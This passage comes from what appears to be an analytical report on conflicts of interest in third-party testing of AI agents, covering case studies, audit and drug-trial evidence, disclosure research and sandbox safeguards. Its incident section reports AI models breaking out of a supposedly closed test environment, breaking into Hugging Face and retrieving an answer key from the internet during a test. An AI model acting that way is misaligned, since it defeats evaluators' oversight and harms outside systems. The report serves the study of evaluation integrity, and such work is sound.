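Chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 12 points in either direction, so a five-point gain from seeing the answers would probably go unnoticed.

With FrontierMath, as in the example, the company with an interest in the score could see the questions beforehand. But OpenAI got this access through a contract, and Epoch AI's managers could have refused it. In the example, R heads S, which receives T's scenarios, so nobody there is in a position to refuse R.

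### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta, which develops AI models, agreed to pay about $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that ranked such models. Scale mainly prepared training data for AI developers, but it also ran the SEAL leaderboards, which use private questions so that developers cannot train on them. Scale has also published or helped to create widely used benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro.

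Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory but kept a seat on Scale's board. Of the prominent AI cases, his position is the closest to R's, but it differs importantly because R has direct authority over the staff of both companies. Wang became a senior manager at the company under test and only an ordinary board member at the evaluator, since another executive took over running Scale. Meta's shares in Scale reportedly carried no voting rights.

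Some of Scale's customers reacted quickly. Reuters reported that Google, then the largest, planned to end most of its work with Scale, and OpenAI was also winding down its work with the company. They seem to have worried mainly that Meta could learn about their research from the training data they ordered. This worry concerns confidentiality more than rankings, but R's position raises a similar problem because T's scenarios are also confidential.

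Neither the stake nor the customers' departures show that Scale changed a ranking to favour Meta. One could compare the positions of Meta's models on Scale's leaderboards with their positions on unrelated leaderboards, before and after the deal. The results would be hard to interpret because Meta replaced most of its AI leadership and released new models after the deal, so real improvement could be mistaken for favouritism, or the reverse.

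The case shows that a tie can drive customers away even without proof of distortion. Customers left without waiting for evidence that Meta had seen their data, and they could do so because they had other suppliers. T may be unable to switch if P's contract specifies S's sandbox.

### Irregular and its clients

Irregular is the only one of the three whose business includes hosting tests. Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. Irregular (2025) said it had raised $80 million, was already earning millions of dollars a year, and worked "side by side" with laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta is also a client, and ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Irregular's website lists Google as a customer.

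Irregular depends on a few large customers and supplies environments for testing their models. It has acknowledged other commercial interests in *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper on security policy. But nothing in the published accounts suggests that the same person represents both Irregular and any of these customers.

Like Anthropic's models, models from OpenAI and Meta reached real systems from a supposedly closed environment run by Irregular. OpenAI and Meta disclosed these incidents in summer 2026. OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic published their own accounts, while Meta's involvement became public through the press, including The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. The table shows how the information spread.

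| Date in 2026 | What happened | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its stored transcripts, stops its cybersecurity tests and identifies three incidents. | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular. | Anthropic |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of an incident involving OpenAI's models. | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account and names Irregular. | Anthropic |
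| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account and names Irregular. | OpenAI |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms that Irregular was involved in its incident. | The Record |
| September | Anthropic reports a fourth incident, from January, in a test built by the same partner. | Anthropic |

The clients and the supplier, Irregular, described the cause slightly differently. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration caused by a "misunderstanding" between itself and Irregular, and said that both could have checked the internet connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly. OpenAI described a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Irregular's spokesperson told The Record that all three companies' cases involved "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and that no issues remained open. The spokesperson would not say whether other clients had been affected.

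Robinson (2026), an overview for lawyers and security specialists, shows that some of the disclosed incidents happened outside Irregular's test environment. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own environment. Another testing firm, Frontier Security, ran a test in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 retrieved an answer key from the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute was running its own tests when agents acted outside their scope. ITPro therefore exaggerated Irregular's part when it reported that every incident disclosed so far had involved Irregular's environment.

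These incidents illustrate how far a company can depend on its supplier to find out what happened. They are not evidence that a supplier distorts results to please its clients. The open connection embarrassed the clients as well as Irregular, so a supplier trying to flatter them would have had no reason to create it.

Anthropic discovered the problem because it had its own transcripts. OpenAI learned of its incident from Irregular, and its public description of the damage relies partly on Irregular's investigation of its own environment. That investigation may well have been thorough, and Irregular reported the problem two days after hearing from Anthropic. But if Irregular had said nothing, OpenAI would have had to find the incident in its own records. T, working only from S's logs, would have been even less likely to find it.

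Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, then signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The company says METR will have wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. It does not say whether METR will have access to Irregular's records and staff. If METR can examine only Anthropic's side, it might establish what the model did but not why Irregular's network was open.

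Robinson points out that the companies' contract terms are not public, so how they had divided responsibility is also unknown. Afterwards, Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Irregular cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic said they would continue to work with Irregular.

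The customers may have had good reasons to stay, since Irregular had admitted the fault and was fixing it, and few firms can build such tests. They may also have found it difficult to leave a specialised supplier they depended on. Either way, the fear of losing clients may deter S less than it first appears, since a supplier can make a serious and very public mistake and keep its largest customers.

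### The Gujarat audit experiment

None of the AI cases has a comparison group, so nobody can say what the results would have been without the tie. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that does have a comparison group.

Gujarat required certain polluting factories to have an annual environmental audit. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee, much as P does with T. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state's pollution regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

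The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half for a new system that lasted two years and changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, to check whether the auditors had reported accurately.
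- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers' readings.

The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers also had engineers repeat measurements at these factories to compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

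Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so it is unlikely that the old system simply attracted dishonest people. The same firm could be reasonably accurate in one factory and misleading in another, depending on who had hired it and who was checking.

The trial is very strong evidence that a tie can change results, because random selection rules out most other explanations and the engineers' readings provided a reliable standard of comparison. It is less informative about which reform mattered most, because the auditors received random assignments, central payment and checks together. The trial therefore can't show how much central payment would have achieved alone. Auditors might have continued to report false readings if nobody had repeated their measurements.

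### Industry-funded drug and device studies

Medicine has much more evidence, although most of it is observational. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical research. Each paper compared studies sponsored by drug or device manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives the main pooled results. A risk ratio above 1 means that industry-sponsored studies were more often favourable to the sponsor's product.

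| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19–1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64–2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 | 29 |

For example, if half of the studies with other sponsors found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of industry-sponsored studies did.

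The row on harms is the closest to T's test, which counts harmful actions, but it is also the least certain. Its interval runs from well below 1 to nearly 3, so the data are consistent with a large bias, no bias or a bias in the other direction. The Cochrane review's figures therefore do not prove that sponsors hide harms.

Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the usual measures of quality. They were about as good at randomly assigning patients to treatments, and somewhat better at hiding from patients and doctors who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks for bias did not explain the more favourable results. Sponsors can still choose a weak competing drug for comparison or leave a disappointing study unpublished, and checking how carefully a study was run reveals neither. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies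 also agreed with their results less often.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) examines trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors often tested the same drugs against each other. In the same match-up, a drug appeared about 50% more effective when its manufacturer paid for the trial than when somebody else did. Companies may pay mainly for studies of products that they already expect to succeed, in which case favourable results could be accurate, but this can't explain the difference here because the drugs were the same.

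Oostrom attributes much of the difference to unpublished trials. A manufacturer that runs several trials and publishes only the favorable ones is doing roughly what R would do by discarding failed batches. In both cases, each result readers see can be genuine.

Sponsors often control the evidence as well. *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials* (Rasmussen, Bero, Redberg and colleagues, 2018) examined 200 industry-funded trials in leading medical journals, all with at least one academic author. The sponsor took part in analysing the data in 146 of them, and academic authors in only 79. Having an academic author therefore did not guarantee that an academic had analysed the data. The study shows that sponsors had an opportunity to influence the results, but it did not measure whether their involvement changed them.

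### What carries over to R's position

The Gujarat trial applies most directly to T, which might soften its report to win another commission from P. But P would have this influence over T even if S were an unrelated company. So the trial is a reason to worry about commissioned tests in general, but adds little to the case against R.

It also does not show what happens when someone with an interest in the result supplies the test environment. The factories controlled their own sites under both systems, and the auditors took the measurements. The reform worked by making the auditors more truthful. Even a truthful T could report a false result if S gave it incomplete logs, and a reform of this kind would not prevent that.

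The medical evidence is closer to R's position in one way, because manufacturers often influence how a trial is run and who analyses the data, as well as paying for it. It also suggests that a careful method and honest individual results are not enough if someone with a stake in the outcome decides which results count. However, a sponsor can choose the question, the comparison and the wording of the conclusions, while S, as the sandbox provider, has no formal say over any of these.

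These studies don't imply that R's position makes a clean report 27% more likely, or that 80% of false passes would disappear if R resigned from S. The effect could be larger than in medicine, where regulators inspect trials and companies must register many of them in advance. It could also be smaller than in Gujarat, where false reporting was routine and a factory could face heavy penalties for an honest reading. R might have little to gain from one test, or might be scrupulous.

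The studies weaken the common defence that professionals with a reputation to protect will report accurately whoever pays them. Gujarat's auditors were licensed professionals, and many of the medical researchers worked at respected universities. This is a reason not to treat R's good character, or that of S's engineers, as sufficient evidence that the results are sound, though it doesn't show that R is dishonest.

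Measuring the effect of a shared representative would require a different kind of study. Researchers could run the same version of a platform on the same scenarios in two sandboxes, one whose provider shares a representative with the platform and one whose provider is unrelated, and compare the recorded failures. T's 50 runs would be far too few. Suppose the agent fails in 5% of runs and the related sandbox records only half of those failures. Researchers would need about 900 runs in each sandbox for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, assuming independent runs.

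Ordinary differences in computing resources can shift scores, so even a clear difference between two sandboxes would not prove that R was responsible. The researchers would need many pairs of sandboxes, some with a shared representative and some without, and companies in R's position would have to agree to take part.

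## What should be disclosed, and does disclosure help?

Until somebody runs such a study, readers have to judge a test partly by what the people behind it disclose about their ties. A disclosure can do up to four things:

- name the tie, for example that R is the corporate representative of both P and S
- explain which parts of the test the tied person could influence
- state what anyone did to limit that influence
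- release material that lets readers check the result

Many disclosures reveal only that a tie exists. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development*, a review of how medical guideline panels manage conflicts of interest, reports that few studies that disclose a sponsor also describe what the sponsor did. Readers then know that bias is possible but, according to *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research*, get no guidance on what to do about it.

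### Four disclosures from 2026

Four AI papers from 2026 show how much disclosures vary. None involves one person representing both a tested platform and a sandbox provider, but each has at least one author with a commercial stake in its subject.

Two of the papers are insiders' assessments of their own products. *APort Vault* is by the company founder, Uchi Uchibeke. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, by Yifan He and colleagues, assesses China's agent-identity platform, and most of He's co-authors work for institutions that operate it. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for the whole field, has three authors who work for Irregular. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) compares ways of generating test scenarios for business agents. Tuan founded the company behind FAOS, the platform whose testing method the paper evaluates.

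| Paper | Names the tie | Explains the possible influence | States safeguards | Lets readers check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *APort Vault* | Yes | Briefly | Yes | Mostly |
| *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* | Yes | Briefly | Mainly promises | No |
| *AI Security Priorities* | Yes | In detail | Yes, peer review | Not through its disclosure statement |
| Tuan and Sanyal | Yes | Denies any, but admits some elsewhere | Some | Partly |

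The security agenda explains the possible influence best. It lists the recommendations that could expand Irregular's market, including standards for red-teaming (simulated attacks on a system) and protocols for auditing AI companies. It also discloses that Irregular's founders hold equity in the company and that its researchers helped design the interviews and workshop behind the paper. Readers can look up these recommendations in the rankings, where red-teaming standards come second for cost-effectiveness and auditing protocols seventh for importance. Outside experts supplied the scores, so the rankings are not evidence of bias, but the disclosure lets readers know which ones to examine.

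Tuan and Sanyal thank the FAOS team for access to the platform and disclose that Tuan founded the company. They state that this relationship "had no role" in the design, analysis or interpretation of the study. But in their list of contributions, they credit Tuan with the formal analysis and part of the methodology. Tuan may have done this work scrupulously, but nobody, including Tuan, can be sure that a founder's interest had no effect on it.

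Tuan and Sanyal disclose a problem in their limitations section that their conflict statement leaves out. One author designed both FAOS's ontology, a structured description of an industry's rules, and the checklist used to judge it. Tuan and Sanyal therefore call their main protection against circular results a "pseudo-control".

The safeguards also differ in strength. Uchibeke discloses the founder's position as a conflict of interest and relies on the design of the test to limit it. Software counts the executed payments to forbidden recipients, so the main result doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. Uchibeke filed the analysis plan before the run finished, although filing before it started would have given more protection.

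The research organisation RAND recruited reviewers for the security agenda who had no financial interest in its recommendations. It gave them the full disclosure statement and asked whether the methods or recommendations favoured the authors with conflicts of interest. This check is more specific than ordinary peer review, but RAND also employed several of the authors, and the statement does not include the reviewers' conclusions.

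Yifan He and colleagues wrote before their platform launched, so they could offer little except commitments. They published the questions they intend to answer and promised to report failures as prominently as successes. They also promised not to treat an absence of misuse investigations as proof that the system works. Because some government data must stay secret, they sort figures into five tiers: already public, publishable after approval, publishable only as a range or trend, describable only in words, and withheld. They will name the kinds of data they withhold. T could adopt a similar scheme for logs that P considers confidential.

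Uchibeke released the most material, including 225,964 evaluations and the code that analyses them. The paper also reports errors and the number of planned evaluations (244,776), and T would need to publish similar figures for its runs. Uchibeke acknowledges several gaps, such as a promised comparison with human judgments that never took place. Without access to the company's systems, outsiders also can't confirm that the tested copy of the software matches the online service.

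Released data let readers check the arithmetic, but not whether S had deleted a run before T received the logs.

### Experiments on disclosure

People who favour disclosure generally expect readers who know about a conflict of interest to discount what they read. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in detail.

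The researchers assigned 147 students to act as advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, they wrote a suggested value for an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses.

In the no-conflict group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the hidden-conflict and disclosed-conflict groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only estimators in the disclosed-conflict group were told this, in a bold note under the advice. Advisers in every group could also earn a bonus for an accurate private estimate, so the researchers could measure how far the advice differed from what the advisers believed.

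| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between advice and the estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Error in the estimator's guess | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Disclosing the conflict raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by only about $2.50, and chance could explain that increase (p = 0.11). Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors than those who did not.

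A weakness of the experiment was that the students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, reported further experiments, including one in which people estimated the sale prices of houses. Estimators had better information, and each kept the same adviser for four rounds. They discounted advice significantly after a disclosure, but still earned less than estimators who didn't know about the conflict.

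Cain and colleagues give two explanations for the worse advice. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect (strategic exaggeration). They may also feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned (moral licensing). *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports stronger evidence for moral licensing, because participants judged misleading advice to be less unethical after a disclosure. The evidence for strategic exaggeration was mixed, since a smaller group of advisers exaggerated less after disclosure.

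In 2019 Sah repeated the main experiment from the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict, but Sah found little or no effect on recipients' estimates, accuracy or discounting. The harm to recipients is therefore less certain than the effect on advisers. The replication still gives little support for disclosure, because recipients did not discount the advice more when they knew about the conflict.

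*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses three other experiments with more encouraging results. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when recipients learned how good the advice had been and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same effect when recipients could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers worked under a norm of putting clients first.

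Cain and Banker object that these experiments made deliberate lies unrealistically easy to identify. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for example, a bad adviser always paid a penalty if the recipient asked for one. Outside the laboratory, advisers can often deny that their advice was biased, and may sincerely believe that it wasn't. Cain helped run the original experiments, so he isn't a neutral judge of the later ones, but Church and Kuang acknowledge the same limitation.

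Both sets of results could be right if disclosure works mainly where somebody can show that the advice was wrong. In the example, disclosing R's position might discourage deleting logs but do little about doubtful crashes, which are harder to disprove. Moral licensing could even make doubtful crashes more common if the provider's staff felt that readers had been warned. However, these experiments tested personal advice, not test environments.

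### Pressure, trust and behaviour outside the laboratory

Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two dice games for prizes. One game had more than twice the expected value of the other, but some advisers gained only if the other person chose the worse game. Among people who received the bad recommendation, 52% followed it when the adviser's interest was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more uncomfortable rejecting it, partly because refusing might seem to accuse the adviser of corruption.

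A customer who reads a test report alone probably feels little of this pressure, but T may feel much more. After R discloses heading both companies, T might hesitate to ask for a second copy of the logs because the request could sound like an accusation. In the experiments, people followed bad advice less often when they could decide in private, had time to think, or learned of the conflict from an outside source. T could reduce the pressure by asking every sandbox provider the same questions, so that R isn't singled out.

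Readers react to disclosed ties, though not always usefully. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* summarises the limited experimental research, which finds that disclosing industry funding lowers people's opinion of a study's quality and their trust in its researchers. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’* describes experiments in which a known conflict reduced trust even though the advice was good and served the client's interests. It also describes a US trial that sent patients letters about their doctors' conflicts. Overall trust did not change, but about a fifth of the patients who remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more.

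Disclosure can therefore reduce the credibility of an honest test and increase that of a biased one. R has a commercial reason to keep the notice short when the test is honest and to advertise openness when it is biased.

Laws that require disclosure have had mixed effects. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts law on drug companies' payments to doctors reduced prescriptions of several types of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors.

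A conflicts policy also doesn't guarantee fewer conflicts. *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012) reports that the American Psychiatric Association adopted a new conflicts policy for the experts revising its diagnostic manual. Nearly 70% of the task force had ties to drug companies, compared with 57% for the previous edition. This doesn't show that the policy caused the increase, but it is a reason not to treat disclosure of R's two roles as resolving the conflict between them.

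### A model disclosure

T should write the disclosure, because R has an interest in how it reads. The facts in this version are invented:

> P paid T a fixed fee to test P's agent, and S hosted the test. R is the corporate representative of both P and S, and owns 30% of P and none of S. Apart from the fee, T has no tie to P, S or R. Staff who report to R built the mock websites, set the time limits and kept the logs. T received copies of the logs after each run but cannot confirm that they are complete. P could point out errors in this report but could not block or change it. T started 62 runs. S discarded 12 of them, saying they had crashed. T saw records of nine of those 12 and agreed that seven had crashed. The results cover the other 50 runs, and an annex lists all 62.

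A one-line notice might read, "P and S have the same corporate representative." This is accurate and much better than no disclosure, but it leaves out whether T controlled the sandbox and whether anyone discarded a run. Depending on how cautious they are, readers might reject a sound test because of the notice or treat the notice as a formality.

Unlike the one-line notice, the longer version lets readers work out how much the missing runs could matter. T disputed that two of the discarded runs had crashed and never saw records of three others. If the 50 reported runs contained no failures but all five of these were failures, the agent failed in 5 of 55 runs, or about 9%.

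The model disclosure also leaves out any claim that R "had no role" in the test, because T cannot know whether R spoke to S's engineers or whether the engineers tried to guess what R wanted. If R says they stayed out of the test, T can report this as R's statement and add what T did to check it.

A more detailed disclosure won't necessarily make an ordinary reader's judgment more accurate. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion's source wanted a high answer, or a low one. Others read only that the source might have wanted to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the students' answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

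The stronger argument for detail is that specialists can check it, and the people who run the test know they will. Loewenstein and colleagues cite earlier research on health and safety warnings, which found that disclosure more often helped because the organisations required to disclose changed what they did than because readers reacted. If S knows that T will publish the number of discarded runs and the reason for each, S has an incentive to discard fewer, which a notice that only names R would not create.

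Consistent disclosures would also help researchers. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* proposes treating conflicts like any other factor that may distort a study's results, so that analysts can adjust for them statistically. If testers used a standard format to record shared representatives, who held the logs and which runs were discarded, researchers could eventually compare many tests to see whether results differ when the sandbox provider and the tested platform share a representative.

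### Where the disclosure belongs

The full disclosure statement belongs near the beginning of the report, before the results. In the security agenda, it comes before the executive summary, so readers learn about Irregular's interests before they see the recommendations. Uchibeke's statement comes after the conclusion, and the abstract doesn't mention the conflict, although the title page names Uchibeke's company. Tuan and Sanyal also put theirs near the end, and their title page lists only a university affiliation for Tuan.

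Many people will read only the summary, so it should disclose the shared representative and the number of discarded runs. Two sentences are enough: "S, which hosted the test, has the same corporate representative as P. S discarded 12 of the 62 runs."

A press release should include at least the first of those sentences, next to the result rather than in a note at the bottom. P will probably write the press release, so T's agreement with P should require the sentence wherever P quotes the result, including on P's website and in its sales material, where "independently tested" is likely to appear without the report.

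Readers may not find the tie disclosed elsewhere. IAS 24 may not require P and S to report their hosting contract as a related-party transaction, and T could meet AEF-1's requirement to be open about methods without naming R.

### When to disclose

R should tell T about both positions before T signs anything, while T can still ask for another sandbox, negotiate for its own copy of the logs or turn the work down. If T finds out after the runs, it can only describe the problem. T should also publish or lodge its rules for discarding runs before the first run, because a rule written after a failure could be designed to excuse that failure.

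Readers need the disclosure at the same time as the result. Cain reviews research showing that false evidence still affects people's beliefs after they learn it was false. A correction after P's launch would therefore probably not fully undo the first impression, even if everyone who saw the result also saw the correction. Most people learned of OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath weeks after its score on the benchmark had made news.

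The disclosure may also need updating. If R became head of S after the last run but before publication, T should give the date of the appointment, because R would not have controlled the sandbox during the test but could still control the stored logs and S's answers to T's questions. If R became head of S after publication, the original result would stand, but P could not reuse the old statement for a new test in the same sandbox.

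## Which safeguards help, and how much weight can a reader give the result?

R heads both the platform company P and the sandbox provider S, so R could have influenced the test. Disclosure makes readers aware of this, while safeguards limit what R could have done. Each safeguard blocks only some routes of influence, and most depend on S's cooperation.

### Keeping R out of the test

Recusal means R takes no part in S's decisions about the test. S's board names another manager, who approves the settings, deals with the tester T and decides how to respond when a run crashes. S should also suspend R's access to the sandbox until the report is out, and record who logs in. R then can't read the scenarios, shorten a time limit or delete a log without someone else's help.

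Recusal does little about deference, because the named manager still works for R and may want a pay rise from R. It also comes too late to improve a hosting contract that R has already signed. The board could have someone else assess the manager's work on the test, but in a small company R may be the only board member. Recusal is easy and worth doing, but outsiders can't see whether R kept to it.

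### Letting the tester configure the sandbox

If T sets the network access, time limits, memory and mock data, S can't adjust them to suit the platform. Publishing S's settings is a weaker substitute, because readers can't easily work out what a different setting would have done. When Cursor reran the coding benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual in a stricter sandbox, the scores differed from those in the standard sandbox by less than 1 point for the model Opus 4.6 and by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max, so no single correction would have suited both models.

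S's administrators run the machines, so they can usually override T's settings. T can check for this by planting failures. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, suggests seeding known violations to test whether an audit method catches them. T could do the same with a dummy agent that forwards a confidential file in five runs, without telling S which five. If S's logs show only three leaks, something is wrong with the sandbox or the logs.

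Controlling the settings is also separate from choosing which tests to run. Buscemi and colleagues warn that if the company under test influences that choice, an assessment can look favourable because of what it omits, even if every statement in it is true. Their software lists the selected tests in the report, so a regulator can see what was not tested. T could similarly list the scenarios that P asked it to leave out.

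### Withholding the scenarios

T can keep its scenarios on its own server and send each one to the sandbox when the run starts, so that P's engineers can't prepare for them. S's staff can still read a scenario once it arrives, and if the runs take two weeks, P could fix the agent's failures between runs. T should finish the runs quickly and record a hash of the platform's software before the first one, so that it can detect any change. Detecting changes is harder if part of the agent runs as an online service that P can update at any time.

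Scenarios also lose their value after use. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that generates personalised content, did not let its researchers tune a later version on formal test data they had already revealed and then present the same data as independent evidence. Likewise, after S has hosted T's 50 scenarios, T should write new ones for P's next version, though writing them may take longer than running them.

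### Registering the plan beforehand

A registered plan states how many runs there will be, what counts as a failure and which crashes justify repeating a run. T files it before the first run, either in a public registry or with someone independent of P and S, so that nobody can fit the rules to the results.

The coding benchmark *Accelerate Bench* (2026) has a rule that T could adapt. It excludes runs interrupted by failures of an outside API or by infrastructure cancellations, but still scores runs in which the agent itself uses up the memory. T would have to add what evidence it will accept for the cause of a crash, because otherwise S could call every failure an infrastructure problem.

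Few AI testers register their plans before testing. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, even though its results show that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent safety finding. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) looked for preregistrations across 635 benchmarks and found practically none. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, does provide a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should state what results would have changed their conclusion and, for full credit, whether they registered these criteria publicly or with a credible third party.

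Preregistration is practical even in a fast-moving field. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its plan in March 2026 and applied it to six models released afterwards, so the plan could not have been fitted to those models' results. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can add stress and lengthen projects, but that researchers recommend it overall. Preregistration does not help T establish whether a crash really happened.

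### Sending the logs to an outside holder

In a hash chain, each log entry contains a fingerprint of the entry before it. Like a root hash, the chain gives little protection if S controls both the log and the means of checking it. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-designed genomes, adds that someone with such control can also cut off the end of the log, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An outsider can detect a rewritten or shortened log if they already hold the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

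S should therefore send these to T, or to another outside holder, as each run proceeds, preferably with the entries themselves. This need not slow the runs much, since *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a logging system designed to add less than a millisecond per event.

Even an unaltered log may have been false or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent and writes its log. They made the harness leave the model's reply out of 14 logs and add an invented sentence to another 14. All 28 logs passed the harness's hash-chain check.

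Dai and colleagues then compared the logs with a second record, written by a separate program outside the harness. This program recorded the messages between the harness and the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. The comparison exposed all 28 false logs. In a later test, with the rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

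This method assumes that the sandbox operator is honest, and a reader can't assume that of S. If S's staff ran both programs, they could falsify both records. T should therefore run the second program itself or get records from another company. Dai and colleagues found that the model's supplier kept its own copy of every call, and all 708 copies they retrieved matched their record. If P's agent uses another company's model, P could authorise T to request these copies. The copies would show what the model received and answered, but not everything that happened to the files in the sandbox.

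Zhao shows why missing records matter more for a pass than for a failure. One authenticated violation is enough to refute a claim such as "the agent never forwarded a confidential file", even if other records are missing. To support the claim, an auditor needs independent evidence that would have revealed any violation. Without it, Zhao's method returns "undecidable". S's own logs are therefore convincing evidence if they record a leak, but much weaker evidence if they don't.

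### Reporting every run

If T reports what happened to every run, as in the model disclosure, S gains little by restarting batches until one is clean. In the earlier example, restarting raised the chance of a clean report from about 8% to 33%.

This works only if T has a reliable count of the runs, so T should start and number them itself. T can't tell from the list whether P rehearsed in the same sandbox beforehand or which reported crashes were genuine.

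### Repeating runs in an unrelated sandbox

T can also repeat some of the runs in a sandbox whose provider has no tie to P or S. This checks all of S's influence at once, including deference that left no trace, without needing S's cooperation. T should keep the computing resources and time limits the same, since these can also change the result.

Repeating a small number of runs mainly catches large distortions. Suppose S reported no failures, but the agent actually fails in 5% of runs. If runs are independent, 15 repeated runs would reveal at least one failure only about 54% of the time, while 50 would do so about 92% of the time. If the agent actually fails in 20% of runs, 15 repeated runs would reveal at least one failure about 96% of the time.

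### A neutral sandbox operator

A more lasting solution is to have the sandbox run by someone with no stake in the results. Waseem, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sandbox*, propose a neutral operator, such as a consortium, a foundation or a university service. A steering group from universities, small firms, larger companies and public bodies would approve major policy changes and settle disputes. Its members would declare their interests and withdraw from decisions where they have a conflict. The operator and the steering group would report regularly on their decisions, spending and audits.

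The proposal also requires different people to request and approve certain changes, such as a larger computing quota. At present R could request such a change as head of P and approve it as head of S.

Waseem and colleagues designed their sandbox for joint projects between companies and universities, but a similar operator could host T's runs. The engineers would no longer work for R, so most of their deference to R would disappear. Some influence could remain if R sat on the steering group or P paid a large part of the budget. T would still depend on P for its next commission.

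The plan would be expensive to run. It calls for quarterly steering meetings, internal audits at least twice a year, monthly vulnerability scans, an annual penetration test by outsiders, and staff on call around the clock for the most serious incidents. The cost makes sense only if many companies share it.

*Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype developed with input from three companies. The people the researchers consulted seemed to care more about clear approvals and audit records than about advanced AI features. But the prototype only simulated hardware allocation, and the researchers did not measure how much extra work the approvals and checks create. The prototype is evidence that software can enforce such rules, but it does not show whether a neutral operator could cover its costs.

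### How much a pass is worth

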